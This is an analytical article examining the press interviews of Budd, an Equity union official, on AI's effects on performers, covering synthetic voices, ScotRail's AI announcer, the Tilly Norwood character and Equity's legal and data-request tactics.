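Budd's press interviews run from June 2022 to late 2025. Reporters usually quoted only a few sentences, and he was speaking for Equity each time, so the interviews are better evidence of the union's case than of his private opinions. He mostly warned at first about what AI would do to performers' work, but by 2025 he was mostly commenting on what companies had allegedly already done.

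### Early warnings about voice work

In June 2022 Budd told UKTN, a technology news site, that Stop AI Stealing the Show was not a campaign against AI. He said the technology could have "various benefits if it is used ethically and responsibly", but that it was increasingly taking jobs from skilled performers because it seemed cheaper and more convenient. He also complained that two government consultations had included no specific questions about performers' rights.

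Budd said audio artists were particularly worried about automated audiobooks, and cited an estimate that the best synthetic voices would reach "human levels" within one to two years. He did not say who had made the estimate or what a voice would have to do to meet it. A synthetic voice that passes for human in a ten-second recorded message might still grate over a ten-hour novel. Li, Tam and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 15 professional voice artists, note that cloning systems need less and less data to produce better speech. That supports the direction of the forecast but is little evidence for its timing. If "human levels" meant acting, the forecast date was probably too early, given what Nick Lynes of Flawless told MPs six months after the two years had passed.

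Budd made a more useful prediction to The Stage after he had moved to the audio job. According to ArtsProfessional, he said the work most at risk was entry-level and low-level: e-learning, automated phone menus and call-waiting messages. These jobs can make up a large part of a voice artist's income, so AI could seriously damage the profession well before it could read a novel convincingly. Newcomers would also lose the jobs they usually start with. Budd called the contracts for AI work "a huge problem" too, because companies often asked performers to give up their rights forever without explaining how they would use the recordings.

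The Conversation's *Actors are really worried about the use of AI by movie studios*, published in July 2023 during the Hollywood actors' strike, quoted Budd as saying that anyone exploiting members' work with AI would "have to get consent from them and many members won't want to". He was probably stating a demand, since the article also noted that the UK had no agreed system for such consent and that actors felt obliged to sign away their rights.

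Consent also protects only people who can afford to refuse, and a background performer who says no to being scanned may lose the day's work. When the Hollywood studios said they had offered a consent rule, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator for the American union SAG-AFTRA, replied that the studios wanted to scan background performers for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever.

Budd also went on the podcast The Last Human Voice to discuss how unions can help performers facing replacement by AI. He was among allies, since the hosts are Mathilde Pavis and the voice artists Annette Rizzo and Marcus Hutton.

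### Talks with AI companies

In February 2024 Budd said that Equity was "industrial [action] ready" as it looked at adding AI terms to its film and television agreements. UKTN based its headline on the remark, *UK arts union ‘ready’ to strike if AI agreements aren’t reached*, which made a strike sound closer than it was. Equity didn't even hold its indicative ballot on digital scanning until 22 months later.

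He also criticised the government's "wait and see approach". Ministers had said they had no plans to legislate on AI in the short term, and Budd argued that everyone would benefit from clear direction on AI and intellectual property. Clarity does not always benefit everyone, since the 2022 data mining plan would have made the law very clear at performers' expense. But Budd added that Equity wanted stronger rights as well as clarity.

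Equity had held "introductory conversations" with ElevenLabs and similar companies. ElevenLabs makes software that generates realistic speech, and had recently raised £63 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Budd said Equity was very open to talks about fair contracts. It is unclear whether the conversations led to any agreement.

Budd told UKTN that the main obstacle was the lack of a body that could bargain for AI companies as Pact does for producers. "It's all very fragmented," he said, with good terms at some companies and bad ones at others. Equity had faced the same problem in games. ElevenLabs was at least prominent enough that a fair contract there might have put some pressure on other AI companies.

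### The legal threat of February 2025

A year later Equity wrote an open letter to the BBC, ITV, Disney, Pact, Audible and the games trade body Ukie. Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025) quoted the letter at length. Companies that own films, programmes and audiobooks were selling AI companies licences to train on their material. Equity argued that this was a new use of performances and had to respect performers' property rights and data protection law. The union said it would defend members whose rights were breached, "including via the courts if necessary".

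Budd described what was happening as "industrial scale theft of our members' data". The phrase suits a developer who copies films from the internet without permission, but is less apt for the letter's main subject, a producer who licenses its own archive. Like the narrator's publisher, such a producer may already hold all the rights it needs, unless data protection law gives the actors a separate say.

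The government had recently published an AI plan that proposed a "copyright-cleared" training dataset of British media. A producer could clear a film for such a dataset without anyone asking the cast.

Deadline and ArtsProfessional both quoted the same letter from Equity. Deadline's story began with the letter's mention of the courts, while ArtsProfessional's *Equity calls on entertainment bosses for protections in AI training* began with the union's call for an "urgent conversation". In the letter, Equity also described "productive conversations" with companies that hire its members to create training material.

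Two weeks later, several recipients of the letter made their own appeal to the government. In Pact's *UK TV, film and audio companies call on Government* (2025), Pact, the BBC, ITV and others asked for assurances that copyright law would keep protecting their content as AI spread. They were responding to the government, not to Equity. Both sides had an interest in stopping unlicensed training, but a producer can oppose that and still hope to sell licences without paying the cast again.

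A BBC spokeswoman later said the corporation was still discussing AI with Equity outside their normal contract negotiations, according to the Deadline report *BBC, ITV fail to negotiate AI safeguards in new contracts*. It is unclear whether Equity took any of the recipients to court.

Disney went on to make a large AI deal that December. It announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and agreed to let users of the video generator Sora make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Equity responded that performers' rights must be central to any future licensing, as reported in BroadwayWorld's *Equity Responds To Disney’s $1B OpenAI Deal, Calling For Stronger AI Protections* (2025). The deal effectively collapsed within six months when OpenAI decided to close Sora, according to Laura Bradley (2026), in *Is Tilly Norwood the Most Dangerous “Actress” in Hollywood?*

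### The ScotRail announcer

In May 2025 Budd spoke up for Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist who said that Iona, the new AI announcer on ScotRail's trains, had her voice. The BBC reported in *'Stop using my voice'* that she had made recordings for the Swedish company ReadSpeaker in 2021. She understood that the company would use them in accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to Iona on ReadSpeaker's website, where it reads aloud whatever a customer types. She had been in dispute with the company for two years when she learned that ScotRail was using Iona.

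Budd told the BBC that Potter was one of many performers whose voice or image companies had copied without full or informed consent, and that their likeness was "effectively being hijacked". In a longer statement to Sky News, whose report appears in Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* (2025), he called it "extremely exploitative" to build replicas under contracts that pre-date generative AI or do not explicitly provide for it.

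ReadSpeaker replied that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to use synthesised voices for businesses and organisations. But Sky News had seen correspondence in which the company appeared to assure Potter's agents that it would never sell the recordings to anybody else. Both statements could be accurate, because a company can keep the recordings and sell only the voice it builds from them. A performer could easily miss that distinction, and it matters little to her if the voice then competes with her for work. The legal dispute is hard to judge without the contract, but the correspondence supports Budd's complaint about informed consent.

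He was also right about competition, at least on these trains. ScotRail used Iona to replace recordings of human announcers, even though one passenger called it robotic and it mispronounced place names. The company said an automated voice gave it more control, consistency and the ability to change announcements at short notice. A human announcer cannot offer changes at short notice, however well she reads, which helps explain why routine announcements are so vulnerable to automation.

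ScotRail at first said it had no plans to remove Iona. That December it introduced a new AI voice based on one of its employees, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). Equity had been helping Potter with her case, but it is unclear how much this influenced ScotRail. The change dealt with Potter's objection to hearing herself on the trains, but the announcements were still made by AI.

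### Tilly Norwood and Briony Monroe

Unlike Potter, who had a recording session and a contract as evidence, the Scottish actor Briony Monroe had only a resemblance to support her complaint about Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer that the production company Particle6 presents as an actress. In October 2025 Monroe told The Scotsman, in a report by Jane Bradley, that she believed an image of her face had been used to create the character. She cited one promotional picture and a scene in the character's showreel that she thought copied her mannerisms. Equity approached the producer for her and later sought legal advice on her behalf.

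Particle6 denied using Monroe's likeness, image, voice or personal data. It told STV News that it had developed the character "entirely from scratch using original creative design" (*'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*).

The resemblance is weak evidence against this denial. Some social media users thought the character looked like Monroe, but also like the film star Florence Pugh, and Monroe said the other pictures did not look like her. Particle6's founder, Eline Van der Velden, told Laura Bradley that creating the character took 15 people six months and more than 2,000 iterations. With so many versions and so many young actresses, one picture was likely to look like one of them.

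Even an honest denial might not settle the matter. If Particle6 used another company's image generator, that generator's developer might have trained it on Monroe's photographs, and the face it produced could be partly based on hers even if Particle6 had no pictures of her.

Budd told STV News in late 2025 that Equity had been fighting for "explicit protections around the use of our members' images and their likeness". In that quotation, he does not mention Monroe or accuse Particle6 of copying her. Even with a new right over likeness, she might not win her case, because she would still have to show that the face was hers and not just similar. It is unclear what became of her complaint. The Tilly Norwood character remains in use, and in 2026 its website listed a feature film, *Misaligned*, as in development.

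### Mass subject access requests

Performers in Monroe's position can try to find out more with a subject access request. Under UK data protection law, a person can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them, where the data came from and what the organisation does with it. The organisation normally has a month to answer and usually cannot charge. In October 2025 Equity threatened to organise mass requests.

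If thousands of performers sent requests to a company at once, it would have to deal with each one separately. The work involved might make a collective agreement look attractive, and some of the answers might give performers evidence for legal claims. But a company can refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and it might argue that requests sent as part of a coordinated campaign fit that description. A developer that has copied millions of videos could also say that it doesn't know which ones show a particular actor.

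When Potter complained to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, it told her that the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. Requests would probably work better against British producers, who know whom they hired and should have the contracts on file. It is unclear how many requests Equity's members have sent.

### Budd and Fleming as spokesmen

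Paul W Fleming has usually spoken for Equity at the height of its dispute with producers. In early 2026 he told BBC Radio 4's The Media Show that a strike over AI would be "incredibly disruptive" to British television, according to C21Media's *Equity gives update on AI dispute with Pact*. Budd has more often explained a technology, a type of contract or a member's case, especially one involving a cloned voice, though he also talked about industrial action in 2024 and commented on the legal threat in 2025. Laurence Bouvard, who chairs Equity's screen and new media committee, has also spoken for the union on AI, including to Laura Bradley for the April 2026 article on Tilly Norwood.

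Reporters chose which of Budd's words to print, and "theft" and "hijacked" are livelier than the qualifications around them. In his longer statement to Sky News, he said that Potter "claims" ReadSpeaker cloned her voice without her informed consent. In the BBC's shorter quotation, he states the lack of consent as a fact, but the BBC may have cut a similar caveat. How often Budd is quoted is also a poor guide to his influence inside Equity, because an official who handles press enquiries about AI will appear often even if colleagues do most of the negotiating.
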